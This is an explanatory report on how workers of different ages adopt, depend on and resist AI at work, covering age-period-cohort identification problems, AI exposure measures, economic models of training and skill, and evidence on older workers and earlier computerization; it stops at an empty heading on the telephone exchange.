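# How workers of different ages adapt to AI at work: adoption, dependence and resistance

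## Age, birth cohort and career stage: what the comparisons mean

Workers of different ages have adopted artificial intelligence at different speeds, and they stand to gain and lose different things from it. Research on the subject draws on surveys, productivity experiments, payroll records, skill tests and opinion polls. Much of it compares younger with older workers at a single moment. The differences it finds may reflect workers' age, rank or occupation rather than their generation, though readers commonly attribute them to generation.

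If today's older workers use AI less because they grew up without it, the gap will close as they retire. If instead people take up new tools less readily late in their careers, employers will see the same gap in 2060.

Most of these tools are built on large language models, which are trained on text and respond to requests in ordinary language. By late 2026 they do much more than answer questions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses as its reference a system that reasons, plans, browses the web and works in standard office software using the worker's own access.

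### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a difference that comes from how old people are, and each generation shows it in turn. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age. A period effect reaches people of all ages at the same time. All three can affect the same outcome. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, give the example of vocabulary. It may grow through early adulthood and shrink in old age (age), later-born people had more schooling (cohort), and radio, television and the internet reduced everyone's reading (period).

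A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort, because birth year equals survey year minus age. Everyone who is 60 in a 2026 survey was born in about 1966, so the survey has no 60-year-olds from other cohorts to compare them with.

Suppose a 2026 survey finds that 75% of 25-year-old workers use AI every week and 40% of 60-year-olds do, with use falling by one percentage point for each year of age in between. Suppose also that everyone who turns 25 after 2026 behaves like the 25-year-olds of 2026. The survey could not show whether people keep the habits of their birth cohort for life or use AI less as they grow older, because either pattern would produce these results.

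| Weekly use of AI | 2026 | 2061, if habits belong to the cohort | 2061, if habits belong to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Workers aged 60 | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Gap | 35 points | none | 35 points |

Any mixture of the two explanations fits the data equally well. In Fosse and Winship's algebra, the age slope in a one-off survey is the true age effect minus the true cohort effect. That difference is −1 point per year in the example. It could reflect an age effect of −1 and no cohort effect, no age effect and a cohort effect of +1, or an age effect of −0.5 and a cohort effect of +0.5.

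A second survey would show whether age or birth cohort explains the gap if nothing else changed between the two surveys, but the spread of AI adds a period effect. Suppose, without the assumption about later cohorts, that a 2036 survey finds 85% use among 25-year-olds and 50% among 60-year-olds. One possible explanation is that use rises by one point with each birth year and doesn't change as people age. Another is that use falls by one point with each year of ageing, while the spread of AI adds one point a year at every age. Both explanations fit every number in both surveys. They also imply the same path for each cohort, so use among people born in 2001 is 75% in both 2026 and 2036. Their predictions differ only once the trend stops. Under the first explanation, if new cohorts stop using AI more than earlier ones, the 35-point gap closes as the older cohorts leave work. Under the second,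 if the spread of AI levels off, the gap becomes permanent.

This is the age-period-cohort identification problem, and collecting more data of the same kind does not solve it. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, shows that age, period and cohort effects of 1 each produce exactly the same data as a period effect of 2 alone, or as age and cohort effects of 2 each with no period effect. All these combinations lie on what statisticians call the line of solutions. Researchers can estimate the line from the data, but they need an assumption from outside the data to choose a point on it. Following the same people for years does not solve the problem either, because a study of one cohort cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of whatever else changed in the meantime.

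The problem affects only straight-line trends, so researchers can still detect a sudden jump in one year or a bend at a certain age. Weak assumptions can also narrow the range of possible effects. In the invented 2026 survey, if ageing never raises use and later cohorts never use AI less than earlier ones, the age effect lies between −1 and 0 points a year, and the cohort effect between 0 and +1. Researchers can also measure the suspected causes directly, such as training or the kind of work people do, since age and birth year are only stand-ins for causes like these.

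The National Academies' *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020) reviewed research on generations at work and found that the vast majority of studies surveyed whoever was easy to reach, and only once. It argued that an employer who notices something about young recruits needs to know whether it will stay with them, will fade as they age, or reflects a change across the whole workforce. One-off surveys cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The few studies that pooled many years of data found little sign of generational differences in work values but pronounced period effects, which are changes that affect workers of all ages.

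That last finding deserves some caution because it concerns values rather than the use of tools, and it predates chatbots. It also comes from multilevel models, which are among the methods Fosse and Winship criticise for relying on hidden assumptions to choose a point on the line. Still, period effects clearly influence AI use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that chatbot use rose in every adult age group in the United States between 2024 and 2026.

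The three effects can also combine. Bell gives the example of a war, a period event that kills mostly young men. Similarly, a fall in hiring that affected only people starting work in the mid-2020s would be a period event concentrated in one age group. It would become a cohort effect if those people never caught up.

### Generation labels

Much public discussion uses named generations instead of ages. *Defining generations* (Dimock, 2019), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, sets out the most common birth years. By this definition, baby boomers turn 62 to 80 in 2026, Generation X 46 to 61 and millennials 30 to 45, while the oldest members of Generation Z turn 29. The US Census Bureau officially defines only the baby boomers, based on the rise in births from 1946 and the fall after 1964. Other organisations use different birth years. The table adds those that Bell reports,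 those in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census shows Millennials overtaking Boomers*, and those that the consulting firm Deloitte (2026) used in its survey of younger workers.

| Source | Baby boomers | Generation X | Millennials | Generation Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimock | 1946–64 | 1965–80 | 1981–96 | from 1997 |
| Bell | 1946–64 | 1965–79 | 1980–94 | 1995–2012 |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | 1946–65 | 1966–80 | 1981–95 | 1996–2010 |
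| Deloitte | not surveyed | not surveyed | 1983–94 | 1995–2007 |

Pew classes someone born in 1995 as a millennial, while Deloitte includes them in Gen Z. Deloitte's Gen Z group also changes with each annual survey, because only adults are included and a new set of 18-year-olds becomes eligible. Part of any change in Gen Z's answers between editions may come from these newcomers.

Dimock concedes that the cutoffs "aren't an exact science" and expects the data to show a continuum rather than a threshold. *5 things to keep in mind when you hear about Gen Z*, later guidance from the Pew Research Center, commits the organisation to using the labels sparingly and warns that popular pictures of a generation often describe its upper middle class. That warning matters for AI at work because office jobs offer far more occasion to use a chatbot than warehouse jobs do. Labels also don't solve the identification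 problem. A survey that finds a gap between "Gen Z" and "boomers" has compared people in their twenties with people in their sixties, and the labels make the gap sound like a cohort effect when it could be an age difference.

### Career stage, tenure and experience with AI

Age is correlated with several other things that researchers measure in its place. Career stage is how far a worker has progressed in an occupation, job tenure is time with the current employer, and seniority is rank. Experience with AI is different from all of these, and nobody had much experience with chatbots before late 2022. A teacher who moves into software at 52 counts as an older worker in a survey, but is new to the occupation and the employer, junior in rank, and quite possibly the heaviest AI user on the team.

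Studies often use one of these as a proxy for another. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records, label workers aged 22 to 25 "early career" and those over 50 "senior". These labels fit most of those workers but would misclassify the former teacher. In productivity research, career stage stands in for age instead. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that AI tends to help novices most on simple tasks. A novice is someone new to the work, so the finding is weak evidence about a 25-year-old with four years' practice.

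AI use can fall with age but rise with rank. Jolles and Lordan surveyed nearly 2,800 employees in early 2025, mostly in Britain, the United States and Italy, for *Bridging the Generational AI Gap*. After controlling for generation, education, sector and several other factors, they found that supervisors were 13 percentage points more likely than entry-level staff to use AI at work, and department managers 21 points more likely. All three older generations still reported less use than Generation Z. Since managers tend to be older, a table by age alone mixes the effects of age and rank. The sample came from professional networks and a paid survey platform, and only about one in twenty respondents held an entry-level job, so these gaps are rough estimates.

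### Exposure, observed use and substitution

Occupation is the other great confounder, and economists handle it with a measure called AI exposure: an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone there uses it. The dominant version comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and the GPT-4 model judged whether AI could cut the time for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. Tasks fell into three main classes:

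- E0: no such saving.
- E1: a language model alone could achieve it.
- E2: it would take additional software built on top of the model.

An occupation's score depends on how much credit the E2 tasks receive. The strictest measure, alpha, counts only the E1 share. Beta, the one most often used, is E1 + 0.5 × E2. Zeta counts both in full. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.2 on alpha, 0.4 on beta and 0.6 on zeta.

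The estimates depend heavily on this choice. On the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed when raters considered only the language models of the day. The share rose to as much as 49% when they also allowed for additional software and other kinds of generative AI. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight to give a speed-up that depends on software that does not yet exist. They also point out that employment studies in 2026 still use the 2023 scores. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses: the raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and barbers scored as fairly exposed.

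AI exposure scores apply to whole occupations, so a 24-year-old accountant and a 60-year-old accountant get the same score, even if one prepares the figures and the other advises the client. Any age pattern in a study that uses these scores has to come from the study's other data, such as payroll records.

Measures of observed use are based on what people do with AI. The best known comes from Anthropic, which matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. The results can differ widely from the theoretical scores. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), data entry keyers score 89% on the 2023 measure and 67% on observed use, while market research analysts score about 53% and 65%.

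Neither column fully describes AI's role in a job. Lawyers, for example, may do their AI work in specialised legal products that Claude's records don't cover. Anthropic's index also depends on the 2023 scores. Mouchel and colleagues explain that the index counts a task only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and has a 2023 score of at least 0.5, so heavy use of AI for a task that scored lower would register as zero.

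A high score on either measure does not show whether AI substitutes for workers, by doing a task in their place, or complements them, by making the work they still do more valuable. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which work alongside pilots. The 2023 exposure scores do not distinguish between the two effects, but Anthropic classifies conversations as "automative" when the user hands over the task and "augmentative" when the user works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the augmentative kind complementary use, because "labor-augmenting" already has a technical meaning in growth economics.

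These labels describe tasks, and workers can gain or lose when AI takes over some of the tasks in their job. Demand for specialists may rise if AI does the easy part of their work and leaves them the rest. If AI does the expert part, more people can do the job and wages may fall. The same tool can therefore threaten a junior employee who spends the whole day drafting and help the senior colleague who used to wait for the drafts.

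### Adoption, dependence and resistance

Adoption means using AI for work at all. Surveys often measure it with a yes-or-no question, which doesn't show what people use AI for or how much they use it. Jolles and Lordan's question covered everything from research and design to managing one's time and wellbeing, and 69% of employees said yes. Those users applied AI to 31% of their daily tasks on average, though the share varied widely.

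A worker is dependent on AI if relying on it has made their unaided performance worse than it would otherwise have been. Frequent use is not enough to show this, since a translator may use AI every day and still translate just as well without it. To show dependence, a researcher has to take the tool away and compare the worker's performance with that of similar people who never had it, or with the worker's own earlier work. Workers can become dependent by losing a skill (deskilling) or by never acquiring it because AI did the work through which people normally learn it (missed skill formation). Missed skill formation is mainly a risk for beginners, whatever their age.

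Resistance covers refusing to use AI, avoiding it where possible, and hiding its use. Low adoption is weak evidence of resistance, since many non-users have no access to the tools or no task that suits them. People who hide their use are adopters, and they are resisting their employer's rules or their colleagues' disapproval. If they also hide it in a survey, they appear as non-users, so a difference between age groups in reported use may partly reflect a difference in willingness to admit it.

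## Economic theory: why age might matter

An older worker may reasonably decline to learn a new tool, because they have fewer working years left in which to benefit from it. Other economic explanations depend less on age itself. A new technology may require skills that people mostly acquire when they start work, or AI may do what beginners can do while making experience more valuable. These explanations have different implications for who uses AI, who loses work and who becomes skilled.

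### The payback period

Learning costs time now and saves time later. It is worthwhile if the present value of the savings exceeds the cost:

b/(1 + r) + b/(1 + r)² + … + b/(1 + r)^T > C

C is the cost of learning, b is the saving each year, r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, and T is the number of years the skill will be useful. Without discounting, the condition is b × T > C.

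Suppose a tool takes 40 hours to learn and saves 2 hours a week. A worker recovers the learning time in 20 weeks, so even someone who plans to retire in a year gains about 50 hours. If retraining takes 1,000 hours and saves 100 hours a year, recovering the time takes ten years, or about 14 if the worker discounts future savings at 5% a year. Even without discounting, a 60-year-old who plans to retire at 67 would lose 300 hours by retraining, while a 30-year-old with the same retirement age would gain 2,700.

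Learning to use a chatbot is much closer to the 40-hour case. The payback period therefore can't explain much of a gap in chatbot use between 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds, because both have plenty of working years left to make up the time spent learning. It predicts a drop in learning close to retirement, mainly for skills that take a long time to learn. Researchers can look for this bend in the age pattern despite the identification problem, as the economist Leora Friedberg did for computers at work.

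T also ends when a skill becomes obsolete, if that comes before retirement. If an AI tool changes so much that users have to relearn it after three years, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old have the same three years to benefit. Rapid change reduces the age difference, but it also makes long retraining unlikely to be worthwhile for anyone.

Employers make a similar calculation when they pay for training, but they count the years the worker will stay with them. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, found that American men aged 55 to 69 changed employers less often in the 2010s than younger men. So training a 58-year-old could be a better investment than training a 27-year-old who will leave in two years.

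Older people receive less training. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that a third of people aged 60 to 65 take part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44. This could be because older people have fewer working years left to benefit from training, or because employers offer them fewer courses. Training may also be harder for older people. An earlier meta-analysis that the paper cites found that they needed more time to master the material and mastered it less completely.

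The consequences are most serious for people who lose their jobs. In Pizzinelli and Tavares's data, young college-educated men who were unemployed found work in just under three months on average, and older ones took about two months longer. Levy Yeyati's model assumes that older displaced workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and give up looking for work more readily. Those assumptions lead fairly directly to its main result, that older workers account for a disproportionate share of permanent exits from work. The model is still useful for showing that young workers can suffer most of the early job losses while older workers make up most of those who never work again.

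### Skill specificity

Some technologies are easy to use but create jobs that existing workers can't easily move into. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) model this problem in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*. In their model, an innovation makes one of two kinds of production more productive. People choose their skills once, when they start work, based on the pay they expect over their careers. After that they can change jobs but not skills. Skill specificity is strong when the two kinds of production reward very different skills, so few people would gain from switching unless pay changed a great deal.

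The model reduces to a simple equation for how much labour each generation supplies to the improved kind of production:

change in labour supply = η × w + ψ × q

Here w is the change in relative pay today, and q is the discounted sum of the changes in relative pay that the generation expected when it started work. The parameter η measures how easily existing workers can switch, and ψ measures how strongly new entrants respond when they choose their skills.

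When skill specificity is strong, η is close to zero. The innovation raises demand for workers in the favoured occupations, but hardly anyone already working moves into them, so pay there jumps and stays high for years. New entrants respond by training for those occupations, where employment grows only as entrants replace people who retire. If η is large, workers of all ages move at once, pay barely changes, and entrants have little reason to choose differently from older workers. Young people therefore respond so strongly partly because older workers find it hard to move.

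Adão and colleagues compared two periods in US census data on men. They counted an occupation as exposed if many of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. The exposed occupations were manufacturing jobs such as machinist and toolmaker in the early period, and included scientists and managers in the later one.

| Exposed occupations compared with others | Manufacturing innovations, 1900–1940 | Information technology, 1980–2019 |
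|---|---|---|
| Employment | Rose quickly, by 1920 | Rose only after 2000 |
| Pay | Changed little | Rose fast in the 1980s |
| Employment response of workers aged 16–29 | 21% larger than that of workers aged 30–64 | 124% larger |
| Tasks | Similar to those of other occupations | Very different |

The 21% difference is not statistically significant. After 1980, older workers showed no detectable movement into the exposed occupations. A slow spread of computers cannot explain this by itself, because pay in these occupations rose long before employment did.

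Older workers do not seem to have avoided computers either. In German data, older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations reported about the same use of computers and the internet. The age gap came from the occupations people entered.

Adão and colleagues also separated changes common to all cohorts (period effects) from changes specific to each cohort (cohort effects). Cohort effects accounted for all the growth in IT-intensive occupations, and period effects for almost all of the earlier shift into manufacturing. Any such split depends on an assumption about ageing.

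The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two episodes that differed in many other ways. The economists lacked good records of what workers did in 1900, so they applied late-twentieth-century task descriptions to both periods. To fit both episodes, they had to change η from zero to a practically unlimited value, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that task differences explain all of that change.

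How the model applies to AI depends on which occupations grow. If the new work is mostly judging AI output in a familiar field, experienced people already have most of the skills. If it is building and running AI systems, most experienced people lack those skills, and the change could take a generation. In the version fitted to information technology, people already working when the innovation arrived could expect to miss about half the eventual adjustment.

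### Codified and tacit knowledge

AI may also favour experienced workers over beginners. Codified knowledge can be taught from text, while tacit knowledge comes from practice. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives investment banking as an example. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and noticing anomalies that the procedure would miss take judgement that bankers acquire on the job.

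Language models learn from text, so they should be strongest in codified knowledge, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, points out that the same task can be the expert part of a junior worker's job and the inexpert part of a senior worker's. The same tool can therefore threaten the junior worker and help the senior one.

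Davis looked for signs of this in wages across 205 US occupations. He measured each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay, which ranges from under 10% for fast-food cooks to over 100% for lawyers. In occupations with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth that was 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium of 40%, there was no clear relationship. Near the top of the range, the same increase in exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. These differences between occupations are small, and the data don't show which workers within each occupation received the raises.

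Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea with employment data. They measured codified knowledge mainly by required education, and tacit knowledge mainly by required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that relied on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that relied on tacit knowledge. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for experienced workers held, but the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance is unsurprising because the measure of codified knowledge is itself based mainly on education, but it leaves weak support for the half of the theory that concerns beginners.

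This mechanism depends on career stage, so a 52-year-old who has just moved into software is as vulnerable as a 23-year-old. Experience may also protect workers only temporarily. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) counts corrected drafts and logged decisions as part of the codified output that language models operate on. Each time a senior employee corrects an AI draft, the correction records a little knowledge that used to be tacit.

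### The training bargain

If AI does the work of beginners, firms may stop training experts. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes how professional firms avoid this problem. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income pays for the training, and the associate accepts lower pay in return for learning. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income but still risks losing the associate to a rival.

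*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models juniors who have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work for seniors in exchange for it. In the model, a junior who can't outperform AI produces nothing of value, but AI can also make fully trained people more productive. The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. Below that level, training gets shorter and may collapse.

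A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces $100,000 a year and everyone discounts the future at 20% a year. The senior keeps all of the junior's output during training, but the junior can leave at any time and earn a living from what they already know. To keep the junior, the senior has to teach fast enough for the junior's potential earnings to grow by 20% a year. That growth cancels the discounting, so the present value of the junior's work equals their starting output multiplied by the years of training. But longer training means starting with a less productive junior. The senior does best by starting the junior at $100,000/e, or about $37,000, and training them for five years.

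The bargain changes only if AI pushes the floor above that starting point:

| Output of a novice who just beats AI | Output of a graduate | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the junior's work to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | n/a | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $25,000 | $100,000 | 4.0 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $47,000 |
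| $60,000 | $180,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $331,000 |

In the fourth row, a firm that spends more than $47,000 on supervising a junior would do better not to hire one. In the last row, AI has raised the graduate's output as well as the floor, and training pays better than it did before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo describes the two effects as being in a race. The theory does not determine which effect will be stronger, and the answer may differ between law and accounting.

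Ide models a whole economy of such bargains. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up equally skilled. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay to work for them but have no savings, and wages can't go below zero. Growth comes from the best experts passing on their skill to several novices at once.

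When machines take over more routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Novices whom the best experts no longer hire work for less skilled experts instead, and learn less. In Ide's numerical illustration, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68%, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts can now find staff. But growth per period falls from about 30% to 10%, and by the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. If each period lasts a decade, as the discount factor suggests, that would be about 30 years after the change.

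No novice loses a job in this version of the model. Employment records could therefore show no decline while the quality of training fell, and detecting this would require data on whom beginners work for. Ide has only anecdotal reports of graduates moving to smaller, less prestigious firms. The result can reverse if AI lets top experts run more projects or creates new tasks for novices.

In either model, firms may train too few people, because part of a trained worker's value goes to later employers and, in Ide's model, to the novices that worker will eventually teach. Firms may also be slow to notice a shortage. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed, and their knowledge remains available until they retire.

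Paying for training would not necessarily solve the problem. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a fall in firms' investment in training from a loss of practice. If workers develop judgement by doing the underlying work, that judgement will weaken when AI does the work instead, even if every junior still attends the courses.

### AI as a source of expertise

The opposing view is that AI gives beginners access to what experts know. In the best-known study, of customer-support agents, novices gained most from AI assistance. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that employers may keep hiring entrants if AI makes less experienced workers more productive. Veterans could then lose out, because their experience would no longer give them an advantage.

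Drawing on his earlier work, Ide reports that AI that needs a human operator helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. The chatbots of 2023 needed an operator, but some systems now plan and complete whole tasks, so findings from early chatbots may overstate what beginners stand to gain now.

AI could also make up for the practice it takes away. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accepts that firms will automate the work on which juniors learn, but argues that AI can generate realistic, personalised simulations that train people faster than a job would. A trainee surgeon or lawyer could see rare cases in a month that would otherwise take years to come up. But simulations bring in no revenue, so juniors would go from earning while they learn to paying for practice, and the training models start from the premise that they can't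 afford to. Subsidies or loans could cover the cost.

A novice who performs like an expert with AI may not have learned what the expert knows. If the improvement disappears when the novice works without the tool, the novice was relying on AI for the expertise rather than learning it.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Adoption | Jobs | Skill | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
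| Payback period | Little age gap for tools that are quick to learn; a drop near retirement for costly skills | Older people who lose jobs are more likely to stop working for good | Older workers retrain less | Age |
| Skill specificity | Little age gap within an occupation | Entrants fill the growing occupations | New cohorts acquire the new skills; older ones mostly keep their existing skills | Cohort |
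| AI replaces codified knowledge | Experienced workers gain more from using AI | Fewer openings for beginners; steady or rising demand for veterans | Fewer beginners learn from the best experts | Career stage |
| AI passes on expert knowledge | Beginners gain more from using AI | Demand for beginners holds up; veterans lose some of their advantage | Beginners learn faster, provided they can later work without the tool | Career stage |

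## Records of earlier technologies: computers and the telephone exchange

Workers who were in their fifties when personal computers reached American offices have since retired, so economists can see how their careers ended. They can also trace the mostly young women who connected telephone calls by hand before automatic dialling. Computers changed what existing jobs required, while automatic dialling eliminated most of the operators' work.

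### Measuring the computer gap

*Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) tracks computer use with questions from the US Current Population Survey in selected years between 1984 and 2017. Older and younger people often do different work, so the paper compares people with the same occupation, education, sex and race.

They wanted to estimate how often an older worker could have used a computer but didn't know how. They called this the knowledge gap:

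knowledge gap = P(computers are useful in the job) × [1 − P(the worker knows how to use them, if they are useful)]

The survey asked only whether people used computers, so Hudomiet and Willis had to make three assumptions:

- People use a computer at work if it is useful and they know how.
- Everyone under 50 learns to use one if the job calls for it.
- Within each group, computers are as useful to workers aged 50 to 69 as to those aged 40 to 49.

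Suppose 70% of bookkeepers in their forties use a computer and 60% of those in their sixties do. Under these assumptions, a computer would be useful to 70% of the older bookkeepers, and 86% of that group (60 ÷ 70) know how to use one. The gap is 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.1, which equals the difference between the two rates of use. A 62-year-old manager who understood spreadsheets but left them to an assistant would count as not knowing how to use a computer. Hudomiet and Willis accept that their measure may show only a difference in use.

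The gap was widest among highly skilled workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when a gap of 0.1 was not unusual. It was smaller among less skilled workers and peaked later. There was never a gap among computer programmers, because they all used computers from the start.

### Effects on work and pay

The Current Population Survey interviews many of the same people again a year later, so it shows who has stopped working. Hudomiet and Willis first checked whether more workers aged 50 to 69 stopped working in years when the gap in their group was wider than usual. But an occupation may lose workers of all ages while it computerizes, so they also compared the older workers with people aged 40 to 49 in the same group and year.

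Suppose that 8% of the older workers and 3% of those in their forties leave in a year with no gap, and that 10.2% and 4% leave in a year with a gap of 0.1. The older workers' rate is 2.2 points higher in the second year. One of those points also appears among workers in their forties, so it can't be due to older workers' lack of computer skills. The other 1.2 points are the estimated effect. This method removes anything that affects both age groups equally, but not the effect of early-retirement offers that employers made to older staff while bringing in computers.

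The real estimates were close to this example. A gap of 0.1 raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 8%. If the whole effect fell on people who lacked the skill, lacking it raised their yearly chance of leaving by 10 to 14 percentage points. Unemployment did not rise by a similar amount because the people who left were not looking for other jobs, so unemployment figures would have missed most of the harm.

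Some of those who stayed cut their hours. A gap of 0.1 raised the yearly share moving from full-time to part-time work by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 5%. It also lowered annual earnings by 6% to 7%. When Hudomiet and Willis compared people who worked the whole year with workers in their forties, the loss was about 2.5%, which suggests much of the lost income came from working fewer weeks. They found no consistent evidence that older workers moved into lower-paid occupations.

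A separate survey, the Health and Retirement Study, follows people into old age. Among workers aged 55 to 59, a gap of 0.1 was associated with about 0.8 fewer years of work by age 65. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.4 years. The survey covers only people over 50, so there is no younger group for comparison.

The effects differed widely between groups:

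| Group | Extra exits per year for a gap of 0.1 (percentage points) | Effect on earnings of people who worked all year |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 | None detected |
| Women | 1.8 | −6% |
| Some college education | 1.9 | −6% |
| College graduates | 1.1 | None detected |
| Office and administrative staff | 2.4 | −6% |
| Professionals | 1.3 | −2% |
| Aged 50–54 | 0.5 | −3% |
| Aged 60–64 | 1.7 | None detected |
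| Aged 65–69 | 1.0 | −4% |

Office staff probably had less choice than professionals about whether to use a computer. Computers also eliminated many office jobs, although the main results barely changed when Hudomiet and Willis controlled for the size of each occupation. Hudomiet and Willis suggest that women were less likely than men to learn to use computers, but the results for women and for office staff overlap because women held most of the secretarial jobs.

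The pattern by age partly fits the payback calculation, although people in their early sixties could also afford to stop work more easily than people in their early fifties. The effect may be smaller after 65 because most people who wanted to leave had already left by then.

### Which came first, computer skills or retirement plans?

People who don't use computers may retire early because their skills are out of date, or they may see no reason to learn because they have already decided to retire early. Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found evidence for both. Nearness to retirement, rather than age alone, explained why older workers used computers less. An earlier version of the paper described computer use as surprisingly flat across most ages, with a decline among the oldest workers. The payback theory predicts this pattern. If ageing itself made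 computers harder to take up, use should have fallen more steadily through the forties and fifties.

Computer users also retired later than non-users. To find out whether using a computer caused this, Friedberg used instrumental variables in a 2001 version of the paper. This method requires a factor that influences whether people use a computer but doesn't otherwise affect when they retire, and the data can't fully test that second condition. The estimates suggested that computer use directly lowered the chance of retiring, but Friedberg had called the causal estimates in the first version inconclusive.

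Hudomiet and Willis avoid only part of the problem by using the gap for a whole group instead of each worker's own choice. If better pensions led older workers in one occupation to plan earlier retirement, fewer of them would bother to learn. The gap would widen and exits would rise, even if computers had no effect on retirement. The comparison with people in their forties does not rule this out.

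When workers retire also depends on whether they expected the change. Bartel and Sicherman (1993), in *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers*, combined measures of technological change by industry with a long-running survey of older American men. Men in industries with high rates of technological change tended to retire later, while an unexpected acceleration led men to retire sooner. They argued that where change is constant, people keep learning throughout their careers and still have useful skills in their sixties. A sudden change, however, requires a lot of retraining at once, which isn't worthwhile for someone about to retire.

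Computerization came as a surprise to the people Hudomiet and Willis studied. Nearly all Americans who had retired by 2017 left high school before computers mattered much in the job market, and many men born in the 1930s had to learn to type before they could learn to use a computer. Generative AI arrived just as suddenly for people who were over 50 in 2022. Someone starting work in 2026, however, can expect AI to keep changing and can plan to keep learning.

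It is harder to establish whether training kept older workers employed during computerization. Bartel and Sicherman's result is consistent with such an effect, but it could also arise if fast-changing industries paid better or attracted men who liked to learn. Friedberg's estimates suggest that computer skills delayed retirement, but they don't show whether a course would have given those skills to people who hadn't sought them out. A direct test would compare older workers who were offered training with similar workers who were not. Hudomiet and Willis could not explain why some older workers learned to use computers while others with the same measured characteristics did not.

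*Twisting the Demand Curve*, a study of digitalization and the older workforce, found that employers' investment in software raised the earnings of workers who stayed in the same job, but the gain shrank after age 50 and was about zero after 65. Investment in other equipment had larger effects on earnings after 50, so it is unlikely that the gain from software shrank simply because older workers had less bargaining power. The finding covers only people who stayed in their jobs, so it leaves out those who lost most.

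### How the gap closed

By the mid-2010s, older and younger workers in most occupations used computers and the internet at about the same rate. The evidence for the later years comes from internet use because the comparable question about using a computer at work was last asked in 2003. Sizeable age gaps lasted into the early 2010s in a few occupations, including property managers and supervisors of mechanics.

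The gap could have closed because older people learned, because those who hadn't learned stopped working, or because younger computer users grew older. Hudomiet and Willis did not measure how much each contributed, but their data suggest that all three did.

Many people learned to use computers in mid-career. Among workers with about ten years' experience in the 1980s, computer use at home rose from roughly 30% to 70% over the next decade. The estimates of early exits imply that some older non-users left work sooner than they otherwise would have. Younger cohorts also moved into the older age groups. Workers in their sixties in 2017 had been 32 to 41 in 1989, and everyone in their sixties in 1989 was at least 88 by 2017.

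So the gap closed partly because older non-users left work and younger cohorts aged, although how much each contributed is unknown. Its closing does not show that the workers who fell behind in the 1980s ever caught up.

The convergence is also evidence against a large, permanent age effect. If being in their sixties made people much less willing to use computers, workers in their sixties in 2017 should still have used them less than their younger colleagues did. A yes-or-no question can't show whether the two groups used computers equally well.

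### The mechanization of the telephone exchange

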